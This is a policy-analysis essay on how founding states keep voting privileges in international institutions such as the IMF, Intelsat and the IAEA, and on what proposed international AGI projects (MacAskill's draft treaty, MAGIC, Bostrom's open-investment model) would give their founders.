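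Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa founded the New Development Bank in 2014 as equal shareholders. Each subscribed $10 billion and received the same number of votes, although China's economy was larger than the other four combined. The most important decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the support of four of the five founders, so no founder can block them alone but any two can. But the founders must together keep at least 55% of the votes, and no later member may hold more than 7%.

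Rival banks have won China few votes in the World Bank and the IMF. Both institutions agreed their main reforms in 2010, three years before China proposed the AIIB. However, the US Congress approved the IMF package in December 2015, a week before the AIIB's founding agreement took effect, and the Obama administration had warned that delay was driving other countries to look elsewhere. The gains since then have been small. Britain, France and Germany have each given up about half a percentage point in the World Bank's reforms, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *The World Bank shareholding review* (2025). The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Why the World Bank's Governance Reform Is Stuck* (2025) puts the total shift in the 2018 reform at 0.5 percentage points. Japan, whose own campaign best supports Lipscy's theory, now opposes letting China overtake it for second place, according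 to the same paper.

Competition may have changed the Bank's work more than its voting shares. The Loop's *Do multilateral lenders perform better under competition?* reports that projects the Bank approved while rivals were entering the field scored up to 0.18 points higher on the Bank's six-point evaluation scale. Projects already under way did not improve, nor did projects at the other banks examined. The effect is modest, and the Bank's own scale may not measure everything borrowers care about.

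The Fund still has no full rival in crisis lending, as Lipscy would expect. The five founders of the New Development Bank set up a $100 billion reserve pool in 2014, but a member can draw only 30% of its allotment without an IMF programme. The strongest evidence against him here is China's rescue lending. *China as an International Lender of Last Resort* (Horn, Parks, Reinhart and Trebesch, 2023) counted $240 billion in such loans to 22 countries between 2000 and 2021. If that lending keeps growing, China will have an outside option in crisis lending, and Lipscy's theory predicts that the Fund's voting shares will then change faster.

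### Influence without votes

In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), Randall Stone doubts that vote shares measure a founder's advantage. He describes two sets of rules in bodies such as the IMF. Formal rules give smaller states some say through voting. Informal rules let the leading power take over when it considers its vital interests at stake, by dealing directly with management, setting the timetable and controlling what other directors know. Smaller members tolerate this as long as it stays exceptional, because they want the leading power to remain and their formal votes protect them in ordinary business. A leading power can therefore give up votes over time and keep the control it values most.

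In 1995 the American government wanted a large loan for Mexico quickly, and in a few days the Fund raised its offer from $7.8 billion to $17.8 billion, by far the largest it had made. Several European directors complained that they had had no time to examine it and abstained. The United States did not have enough votes to approve the loan alone, and it did not need a veto.

Stone's account also fits the studies of loan conditions, which found easier terms for politically important countries. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (Druschke and Nievas, 2026) finds that about 70% of IMF and World Bank money goes to countries aligned with the G7, a group of large Western economies and Japan that together hold 41% of the Fund's votes. The 70% figure is suggestive at best, since aligned countries may be more numerous or in greater need.

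It is easier to show that informal influence exists than that it replaced lost votes. If it did replace them, American influence over particular loans should have grown, or at least held steady, as the American share of votes fell from almost a third to a sixth. Most of the statistical evidence begins in the 1990s, when the share was already below 20%. The United States also had informal influence in the early years, as when the Fund's Board adopted the American view of loan conditions in 1952.

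### Britain, France and the IAEA Board

Britain and France have kept their vetoes despite their decline in relative power. Lipscy reports that Japan has outranked both since roughly the 1970s on one widely used index of national capabilities. In 2010 Japan and Germany together paid about a fifth of the UN's regular budget, while China paid 3.2% and Russia 1.6%. The Charter's amendment rule explains why nobody could remove the British and French vetoes, but not why so few governments have tried. One plausible reason is that other states have little to gain from removing them, since neither country has cast a veto since 1989. The vetoes were also worth less without matching power, as the Suez operation showed in 1956.

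The IAEA Board presents the opposite puzzle. Its designated members have hardly changed in fifty years, although none has a veto. Lipscy's theory partly explains this, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on a single inspectorate and a dissatisfied state has no other to join. It does not explain why the Board more than doubled its elected seats. Members seem more willing to add seats than to take one from an incumbent, as when the Security Council expanded in 1965.

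### What so few cases can establish

A comparison this small can refute general rules. Britain kept its veto as its power declined, so privilege does not always decline with power. The IAEA Board shows that a privilege can last without a veto to protect it. Intelsat shows that a state will sometimes give up a majority it could legally have kept.

It is hard to measure how much each cause contributed. At Intelsat, the duty to renegotiate, Europe's growing capacity and Washington's falling stake all worked against American privileges at about the same time, so their effects cannot be separated. The cases are also related to one another. The United States helped to write the rules in all of them, and the same few officials drafted the texts for both the IMF and the World Bank. The table also includes almost no failed institutions, where privileges might have driven members away.

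Researchers can enlarge the sample by treating each member's vote share at each review as a separate observation, as Lipscy does for the Fund and the Bank. This gives a better estimate of how fast shares adjust in each institution. It cannot show whether competition explains why one adjusts faster than the other, because the hundreds of observations come from only two institutions, which differ in more than their exposure to rivals.

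## What proposals for an international AGI project would give its founders

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Several researchers have suggested that governments build it together. The most detailed proposal, modeled on Intelsat, would give the United States 52% of the votes, a smaller majority than the country held when Intelsat began.

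William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, wrote that proposal. He wants one project with a monopoly, so that its managers can slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking them. He also wants to stop any single country from controlling the result. He compares an international project with an American government project, regulated private companies and a project led by the UN. He concedes that an international project could be more bureaucratic or leak secrets more easily than the first two, or concentrate more power than regulated competition would.

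### The case for few founders and an American majority

In March 2025, Forethought published a report on Intelsat by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar. The report gives two reasons for starting an international AGI project with a handful of allies. A small group can negotiate faster and run the project more easily afterwards. It also faces fewer legal obstacles, such as American export controls, when it shares technology with military uses. Leaving out China could make a race or a war more likely, so the report suggests two tiers, with full technical access for a few founders and more limited access for later members.

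The argument for American predominance is that the United States leads in AI and would probably insist on a dominant position in any joint project. Weighted voting would give it one, and requiring larger majorities for important decisions would leave its allies some influence. Forethought acknowledges that if the American lead in AI were growing, the United States would be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control, as it did in 1964.

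The allies would have more bargaining power than Europe had in 1964, because the most advanced chips come from TSMC in Taiwan and the machines that make them come from ASML in the Netherlands. This could win them better terms, but it could also slow the talks if they held out for more. The 2025 report left membership, voting shares and enforcement for later work.

### The draft treaty of 2026

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill proposed an organisation called Intelsat for AGI, which would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and would own the resulting systems. The note ends with a draft treaty in plain English.

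MacAskill's proposed project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen for their place in the semiconductor supply chain. He leaves Taiwan out to make Chinese participation more likely. China could join later, but he assumes the United States would not accept it as a founder.

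Members would pay for the project in proportion to their equity, and equity would determine votes.

| Holder | Share of equity (%) | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | Yes |
| Eight other founders together | 15 | Yes |
| Later members, who buy shares in stages | 23 | Countries only, not companies |
| All countries in good standing | 10 | Apparently none |

The draft fixes these portions in advance, so newcomers would not dilute the American share the way they did in the first Intelsat. The nine founders, with less than a tenth of the world's population, would hold 67% of the equity.

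Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds. The draft's list of these includes:

- which company develops the AGI;
- limits on the values and rules that developers train into it;
- when to deploy a system or release its weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run it;
- whether to exclude a willing applicant;
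- enforcement, and amendments to the treaty.

The list does not include approving members' own AI projects or changing the limit above which they need approval. Members promise not to train large AI models without the organisation's approval, and the limit starts at 10²⁷ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). As drafted, the United States could apparently make both decisions alone.

### Who could pass a major decision

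MacAskill gives the United States 52% of the votes, the same as its share of the equity. That is far more than the third it needs to block a major decision, but it is less clear whether the United States could pass one alone. Companies' shares carry no votes, and the reserved 10% probably carries none either, since the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. MacAskill does not explain whether these shares count towards the total. If they don't, the US share of the votes would be higher than 52%.

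The table works out both possibilities, first with no outside country having bought shares and then with outside countries owning all 23 points.

| Shares that count | Points held by outside countries | American share of votes | Support the United States needs from other members |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 0 | 52% | 14.7 of their 15 points |
| All 100 points | 23 | 52% | 14.7 of their 38 points |
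| Only shares with votes | 0 | 77.6% | None |
| Only shares with votes | 23 | 57.8% | 8 of their 38 points |

If all shares count, the United States would at first need the support of almost every ally to amend the treaty, and any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could block an amendment. If only shares with votes count, the United States could amend the treaty by itself until outside countries had bought more than 11 percentage points.

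In MacAskill's summary, major decisions also require the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, so the United States could not make them with its majority alone. It would need the support of five of its eight allies, and any four founders could block a decision. The draft treaty omits this rule, which removes the allies' main protection against the American majority. The omission may be only an oversight in what MacAskill describes as work in progress.

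Two other safeguards appear in the proposal but not in the treaty text. Founders would hold parts of the encrypted weights, and at least six of the nine would have to cooperate to decrypt them. MacAskill mentions Shamir's Secret Sharing, which divides a secret so that a set number of holders can reconstruct it and a smaller group learns nothing. Leaders of all the founding states would also have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres.

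Half the project's computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding states. The founders would hold switches that could destroy the chips, to deter the United States from seizing the data centres once AGI exists. At that point the switches would matter more than encryption of the model weights, because the project has to decrypt the weights to use them. MacAskill does not specify whether one leader could use a switch alone. If so, New Zealand would have a veto over the whole project. He concedes that the United States might refuse the switches, and suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those.

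Countries with more than 1% of the investment would get seats on the governing board. The eight smaller founders would together hold 15%, an average of almost 1.9% each, but the draft does not divide that share among them. If they divided it in proportion to their economies, New Zealand would have well under 1%, too little for a seat.

### Terms for everyone else

Any government could buy shares if it accepted the rules, and so could companies worth more than $1 trillion. An applicant could be turned away only by a two-thirds vote. Members would share the profits and could buy the most advanced chips.

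A country that stays outside could still be "in good standing" if it trains no large models without permission and commits no cyberattacks or other aggression against members. It would then receive:

- part of the reserved 10% of equity, half of which the organisation would divide equally among countries and half by population;
- access to the project's AI systems and trade in AI products;
- a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty.

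If 180 outside countries qualified, one with 1% of their combined population would own about 0.08% of the project. Outside countries that did not qualify would lose all AI-related trade. The members would decide by a two-thirds vote which countries were in good standing, and the country being judged would have no vote. As at the IAEA, the privileged states would apply a criterion set in the text.

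### How the terms change and when they end

Amendments need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block any attempt to reduce its share. The draft also describes the whole treaty as interim. Members must agree definitive terms within five years of AGI being developed or by 2045, whichever comes first. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI has been developed.

The draft doesn't specify who appoints the committee, what majority the definitive terms need or what happens if members miss the deadline. It also has no clause on withdrawal.

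Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues for an explicitly interim arrangement among democracies, with definitive terms to follow, because the first AGI project might grow into something like a world government if AI systems improve very quickly. Rules that its founders wrote in a hurry would then govern far more than a technology project.

### MacAskill's reasons and doubts

The central proposal in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is to give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and leave daily management to the United States. MacAskill considers this better than the likely alternative of the United States controlling AGI alone. He also thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than one country, because each member will fear the others and demand checks.

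He gives the United States several reasons to accept limits. Allies would share the cost, supply skilled researchers and guarantee its access to chips. If it refused, they could withhold semiconductor equipment or build a rival project, as European governments built Airbus to compete with Boeing. He suggests that the other democracies form a coalition before they approach Washington, as European governments did in 1963, to strengthen their position.

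He calls the group of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and defends it only as perhaps the best arrangement the United States would accept. This is a reasonable argument for a large American share, but it does not explain why the treaty text gives the United States sole power over so many ordinary decisions. Washington might accept sole power over fewer decisions if allies control parts of the supply chain that it cannot replace.

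MacAskill also expects many of his details to be wrong, and Forethought does not currently plan to continue the work. In a footnote to Forethought's newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable. He now thinks it more likely that AI improving its own software will have modest effects, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI systems that do what people intend.

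### The Multinational AGI Consortium

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), an earlier plan, contains far fewer rules. It would make one facility the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training above a limit initially set at 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of MacAskill's limit. They would also deny advanced chips and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed outside or broke the rules.

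In one proposal, powerful states such as the United States and China might sponsor the treaty with some early supporters. The sponsors would have to credibly commit to letting every other country take part. Members would share the benefits equitably, starting with scientific results such as medical advances. The facility would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, rather than mostly in the founding countries.

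Membership would not bring access to the research. The proposal calls for strict security checks, and the project would vet findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states. Many countries would therefore join the ban while a few people worked on the systems. The proposal lists criteria for choosing those people, such as expertise, security and international representation, but does not specify who would choose them. It has no voting rule, amendment procedure or end date. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil restated the plan the same month in *Taking control* (2023), promising "democratic oversight" but leaving innovation to wait until "world leaders and AI experts" judged it safe.

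A proposal without voting rules is not clearly more equal than one with them. If the United States and China drafted the treaty, they could reserve votes for themselves, as the drafters of the UN Charter did, and contradict only the 2023 text's general promise of inclusion.

### Shareholders instead of member states

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more existing AI companies open their shares to investors everywhere, including foreign governments and rivals of the host country. Governments would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo" with improvements, and he offers it for comparison without being strongly convinced that it is best.

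In his main example the company is American. The host government could block products it considers unsafe and would collect most of the tax on the company's profits. In return it would give up some powers, for example by promising not to nationalise the company or force foreign shareholders to sell. Other countries would vote as shareholders, regulate sales in their own territory and perhaps host data centres.

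Bostrom argues that this would spread ownership more widely than an American state project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If Americans alone, who are 4.2% of the world's population, owned the project in equal shares, the coefficient would be 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership worldwide.

The comparison is fair for profits but less so for control. Bostrom allows for several classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and the 1,000-vote shares could go to key parties as founder shares. The numbers are only illustrative, and he would like votes to be widely distributed too. But if 1% of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, that 1% would carry 91% of the votes. A company's founders could then have a larger privilege than the United States would under MacAskill's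 treaty.

Foreign investors would also depend on American promises. Bostrom suggests backing these promises with treaties, data centres abroad and a technical lock. The lock would keep data centres running only while a minimum number of countries sent them signed messages, so a large group of foreign countries could stop the project but no single one could. He admits that governments might prefer an Intelsat model, because it seems more legitimate and keeps their profits out of reach of American taxes.

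### The privileges compared

| | Forethought (2026) | Hausenloy and colleagues (2023) | Bostrom (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Nine named democracies | Perhaps the United States, China and early supporters | A company's owners and its host government |
| Votes | United States 52%, other founders 15% | Left open | By shares, perhaps in unequal classes |
| Majorities | Half; two-thirds for major decisions | Left open | Left to the company's charter |
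| Later entrants | May buy up to 23% in total | All states; research access only after vetting | Anyone who buys shares, perhaps with a 20% limit per country |
| Changing the rules | Two-thirds of votes | Left open | Company charter and national law |
| Expiry | Five years after AGI or 2045; no rule if talks fail | Left open | None |
| Founders' main privilege | American majority and veto; data centres only in founding states | Sponsors could write the missing rules | Founder shares; host country's taxes and regulation |

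### How far governments have gone

None of these plans came from a government. Bostrom wrote in mid-2025 that no international organisation was running an advanced AGI project, and that no national government was publicly known to be running one. He thought a single project replacing both American and Chinese efforts was a remote prospect. In January 2026 MacAskill described many of the demands that allies might make of Washington as "far outside the current realm of likelihood".

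Official proposals had been more modest. In 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a scientific panel, better coordination and help for countries with less expertise, and the General Assembly set up the panel in August 2025. China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025 as a forum for coordination, and neither it nor the UN panel was designed to build AGI.

MacAskill thinks an international project would become much more likely if American leaders expected AI to improve itself very rapidly. They would then be willing to give up more, and other countries would be afraid enough of being shut out to make more extreme threats. He thinks American leaders are more likely to treat AI as a technology on the scale of electricity or the internet, in which case the project's main attraction for them would be sharing the cost.

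## Whether an AGI consortium would repeat the pattern

MacAskill's plan for an AGI consortium copies Intelsat's use of interim terms that members must later replace, which put the end of American control on the agenda. Whether the consortium would end the same way depends on whether the leading state would demand a majority, whether other states would accept one, whether that majority would lapse, and, if it did not, whether the members could remove it. The institutions founded since 1944 offer fairly good evidence about what leading states demand and what others accept, but predicting how a majority would end depends much more on forecasts about AI.

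### What the leading state would demand

Based on this record, the United States is more likely to insist on a veto than on a majority. It obtained a veto in the Security Council, the IMF, the World Bank and early Intelsat, but a majority only in Intelsat. At Bretton Woods, when no other country could have replaced its money, it accepted 28% of the IMF's votes. Forethought's draft treaty gives the United States 52%, on the assumption that it would not settle for less. That may be right, since routine decisions in an AGI project could matter more to Washington than routine loans did.

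MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, also want to give each country a fixed voting weight. After AGI, they argue, a country could multiply its population very quickly with digital citizens, so a rule of one vote per person would reward whichever country grew fastest. One vote per country would give people in around a hundred small states at least a hundred times the voting power of an American. They concede that fixed weights could become very disproportionate over time, as the British and French vetoes have.

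Another plan would put two states in charge. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty to stop AI development before it produces systems far more capable than people. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council because their participation matters most. The council could later add states with significant power or particular leverage over AI. This resembles the IAEA's test for designated seats, except that parties to the treaty would promise not to advance AI, so a state could not earn a seat by catching up in AI research. In this respect, the ban would work much like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date.

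### Why other states might accept

Intelsat is good evidence that allies will join on unequal terms when they cannot build a rival. MacAskill expects allies to face a harsher choice over AGI, because an American project without them could leave them with little control over the technology. Forethought adds that a small part of a very large benefit may be worth more than a fair part of a modest one. Bostrom argues that even someone who ended up with ten solar systems instead of 1,000 galaxies could satisfy most personal needs. These arguments apply to wealth more than to power. A government could be very rich and still have no way to refuse a stronger state's demands, and Bostrom grants that many actors care about their relative position.

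China is less likely than the allies to accept such terms. Bostrom thinks rivals might run their own projects even if they owned many shares in an American one, because Washington could restrict their access to the best systems. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable, citing espionage and military uses. The draft treaty on superintelligence has the two governments leading together, but its purpose is to stop development. Rivals can check that each has stopped more easily than they can jointly build a technology that each wants to keep secret.

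The same 2025 paper proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and Western AI companies, modelled on the programme that built the F-35 fighter. That programme's three tiers of partners reflect how much each government pays, how much technology it receives, whether it can bid for contracts and how early it gets aircraft. These tiers are more open than a fixed list of founders, since a government can move up by paying more. But the leading state still decides who stays. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey, which made parts for the aircraft, after Turkey bought Russian air-defence missiles.

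A second-tier member of an AGI project would depend even more on the leader. A country that has received its aircraft can fly them for some time without further help, but one that rents access to an AI system can lose that access overnight. Staying out of the wider arrangements would also put a country at a disadvantage. The paper suggests that states which refuse to join an international AI inspection agency should not be allowed to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

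### When the leader expects to get stronger

The best reason to doubt that an AGI consortium would follow Intelsat's course is that the leader in AGI may expect its advantage to grow. In 1964 all the parties to the Intelsat talks expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States could trade later influence, which it expected to lose anyway, for control over the early decisions. AI that can do AI research might instead widen the leader's advantage, and Forethought concedes that the United States would then be less willing to make such a trade.

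Much depends on whether the founder's lead grows or disappears. In an invented example, a founder accounts for 60 units of a consortium's use and the other members for 40. Votes are proportional to use, and amendments need two-thirds of the votes. The founder loses its lead if its use doubles every five years while the others' use quadruples, and extends it if those rates are reversed.

| | Lead shrinks | Lead grows |
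|---|---|---|
| Use after 5 years (founder, others) | 120, 160 | 240, 80 |
| Founder's votes after 5 years | 43% | 75% |
| Use after 10 years (founder, others) | 240, 640 | 960, 160 |
| Founder's votes after 10 years | 27% | 86% |

If the founder's lead shrinks, the founder loses its majority after about three years and its blocking share after about eight. This is roughly what happened to COMSAT once Intelsat recalculated shares every year. If the lead grows, the same rule gives the founder two-thirds of the votes after about two years, enough to amend the treaty alone. If the treaty had a clause ending all its terms after five years, the founder could delete that clause in the third year. Votes based on capital would have the same effect if the founder invested its growing profits.

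Fixing vote shares, or requiring most member states to approve an amendment, would prevent the founder from deleting the expiry date. But the expiry date still might not help the other members. Suppose the project yields gains of 100 a year, and the original terms give 60 to the founder and 40 to the others. When the terms expire, the two sides must agree on new ones or separate. If they agree, each side gets what it could make alone plus half of what cooperation adds.

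| Path | Gains if they separate (founder, others) | Original terms, no expiry | New terms after expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead shrinks | 30, 30 | 60, 40 | 50, 50 |
| Lead grows | 80, 10 | 60, 40 if the founder stays | 85, 15 |

The expiry date raises the other members' gains from 40 to 50 if the founder's lead shrinks, but cuts them to 15 if it grows, because the original terms would then have protected the weaker members. Keeping those terms would not protect them either, since the founder could make 80 by leaving and only 60 by staying. A leader that readily accepts an expiry date may therefore expect to be stronger when the date arrives.

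It is uncertain whether an AGI leader's advantage would grow. MacAskill and Hadshar describe a path on which AGI quickly produces superintelligence, and the project that owns it gains a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world. They say this depends on how fast, long-lasting and concentrated the improvement is, which nobody knows. They also list outcomes in which bottlenecks slow AI down and competitors soon catch up. If AI improves itself only modestly, as MacAskill now thinks more likely, Intelsat would be a better guide. But a leader negotiates according to what it expects, so even a mistaken belief that its lead will grow could make it refuse to share power later.

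The consortium's rules could also preserve the lead. The American position in Intelsat weakened partly because Europe was developing its own satellites and launchers. Members of MacAskill's consortium would need approval to train large AI models, so they would be giving up the kind of effort that strengthened Europe's bargaining position. This restriction could let the project slow down safely, as he intends, and still leave the allies weaker at the next negotiation.

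### Enforcing a promise to renegotiate

Founding powers have usually kept their promises to hold discussions. The General Assembly voted in 1955 on whether to review the Charter, the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in 1995 to decide its future, and Washington hosted the Intelsat conference. None of these promises required a founding power to give anything up. Forethought listed as an open question whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member that had gained a decisive strategic advantage.

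Negotiators could change what happens if the talks fail. Under the 1964 agreement, the interim terms continued, which suited the United States. An AGI treaty could instead cut the leader's votes to 40% when the deadline passed, or suspend training until members agreed. The leader would then lose by delaying, but a suspension would let any state able to block agreement stop the project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) identifies a related danger in agreements that restrict AI until governments have created a joint project. If the restrictions cannot end until a particular state takes part, that state has considerable influence over keeping them in force.

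A leader that no longer needed the others could ignore any of these clauses, so several proposals rely on hardware instead. MacAskill would distribute switches and parts of the encrypted model among the founders. Bostrom notes that if the United States broke its promises, governments could, as a last resort, seize the data centres on their territory. The 2025 paper on four institutions describes chips that would start a training run only after all the parties had approved it with cryptographic signatures, and compares this to distributing a veto.

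Such controls penalize breaking the agreement, which is what the example requires. But under MacAskill's proposal, half of the computing capacity would be on American soil. In his milder version, each founder could destroy only its own chips. If founders owned chips in proportion to their equity, the eight allies could destroy between 15% and 22% of the total, depending on whether shares outside the founding group counted. A leader that could replace those chips in a few months might accept the loss. It might also doubt that an ally would destroy its own investment. No government has yet tested controls like these in a dispute with another, so their strength can only be forecast.

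If the controls failed, members could not vote to end the American majority, because amendments need two-thirds of the votes. They would have to leave and build a rival. Airbus, MacAskill's example, took about three decades to overtake Boeing. A rival to the consortium could find it harder to catch up, because the consortium's AI could help design better AI.

### What the allies could withhold

The case for the allies begins with America's current dependence on TSMC's chips and on the ASML machines that print their circuits. In the example, suppose losing these supplies would cut what the founder could make alone from 80 to 50. Staying on the original terms would then be worth more to the founder than leaving. If the terms expired, the others would get 30 instead of 15.

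This leverage may not last. Forethought calls the suppliers "currently irreplaceable" but adds that this could change if the United States built its own industry, or once it owned enough chips to develop AGI. Allies cannot withhold chips they have already delivered, so they would be strongest before signing and weakest when the treaty came up for renegotiation, which in MacAskill's draft could be as late as five years after AGI. Europe was in the opposite position in 1964, so it had good reason to postpone the argument. Allies negotiating an AGI treaty would do better to demand permanent protections at the start than to rely on a promise of better terms later.

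The leverage would also be hard to use. Taiwan depends on American military support, and MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group. ASML's most advanced machines contain American components, so Washington could retaliate. An embargo would need the suppliers to act together, but each would profit by selling while the others refused.

MacAskill lists other threats that allies could make, such as closing their markets to American AI, forbidding their citizens to work on it, or even attacking data centres. He argues that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the consortium would ask little of the United States, and in a footnote he says the same was true of Intelsat. But this argument works only for small demands, and an ally seeking a real veto over the use of AGI would need a credible threat.

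### A shared project or an American one

An unequal consortium may still be better for the allies than an American project in which they have no votes. It could also make dictatorship less likely. MacAskill and Hadshar illustrate this with a simple model in which the leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of having authoritarian ambitions. The risk of an attempt to make the AGI project autocratic is then 20% if one leader controls it, but 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, if four leaders would have to cooperate.

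The calculation treats the four leaders as independent, but political movements cross borders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worldwide shift has a one-in-ten chance of happening, and that each leader's probability is 65% if it does and 15% if it doesn't. The average remains 20%, but the chance that all four have such ambitions rises about elevenfold to 1.8%, which is still much lower than 20%. A reader's comment under the forum version similarly objects that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home. The more serious limit is that the model counts the leaders who must cooperate rather than all the members, so it counts only one leader for decisions that the United States can take alone.

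The paper that proposes the F-35 model compares private, national and American-led allied projects on seven properties. It ranks the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding hostility between states, second for security, and last for feasibility. On these rankings, which are the writer's judgements rather than measurements, the option with the best expected results is also the hardest to set up.

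MacAskill and Hadshar point out that other states could check a single country's AGI project by threatening war or withholding chip-making equipment. These threats would be less likely to work against a consortium that had more military power and contained the whole supply chain. Bringing chip suppliers into the consortium might therefore restrain its leading member but leave countries outside with less protection. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any single signatory, so its managers would be a concern as well as its leading member.

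### Critics of a single project

MacAskill's research group, Forethought, has also published the most direct criticism of centralising AGI development. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, very tentatively, that a single Western project would probably be worse than several because it would concentrate too much power. Competing companies have the expertise and motive to expose one another's misconduct, and they sell their services more widely. A single project would also work more closely with the US government, so each would be less able to check the other. Rules could reproduce some of these restraints, but officials could repeal them, or the project might end up "ignoring the checks and balances once it has huge amounts of power".

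MacAskill can answer that foreign governments would provide checks that a purely American project lacks, but those checks depend on the allies' ability to enforce their votes. The note's other argument, which applies whoever governs the project, is a forecast that China would respond to Western centralisation by speeding up and trying harder to steal the technology. A monopoly meant to allow a pause might then produce a faster race. According to the note, however, China might lack the computing power to respond, and one project might be easier to secure than several.

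The note offers several alternatives to a single project with full control:

- several companies could continue, with a central body approving any significantly more capable system;
- the leading company could have to sell cheap access to systems close to its best;
- it could also have to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one;
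- a central project could do only the basic training and safety testing, and private companies would adapt and sell the results.

Each measure limits how far the leader can pull ahead, whereas a promise to renegotiate leaves the lead alone.

Bostrom objects that new international bodies are slow to create and often slow to act, and that a staff drawn from nearly 200 countries would struggle to keep secrets. The secrecy objection is weaker for a project with nine founders. His alternative is to let anyone buy shares in AI companies. This relies on property law that courts have long enforced, and it gives wealthy people in many countries a personal reason to resist a seizure. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely owner of AGI to become a world government, because its own government can take control of it. They see that possibility as a reason to prefer a government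 project from the start, since a hurried takeover would probably exclude the allies.

Both company-based plans would leave the allies without a vote on American regulation, but the allies would be free to develop their own systems. MacAskill's draft would allow that only with the consortium's approval.
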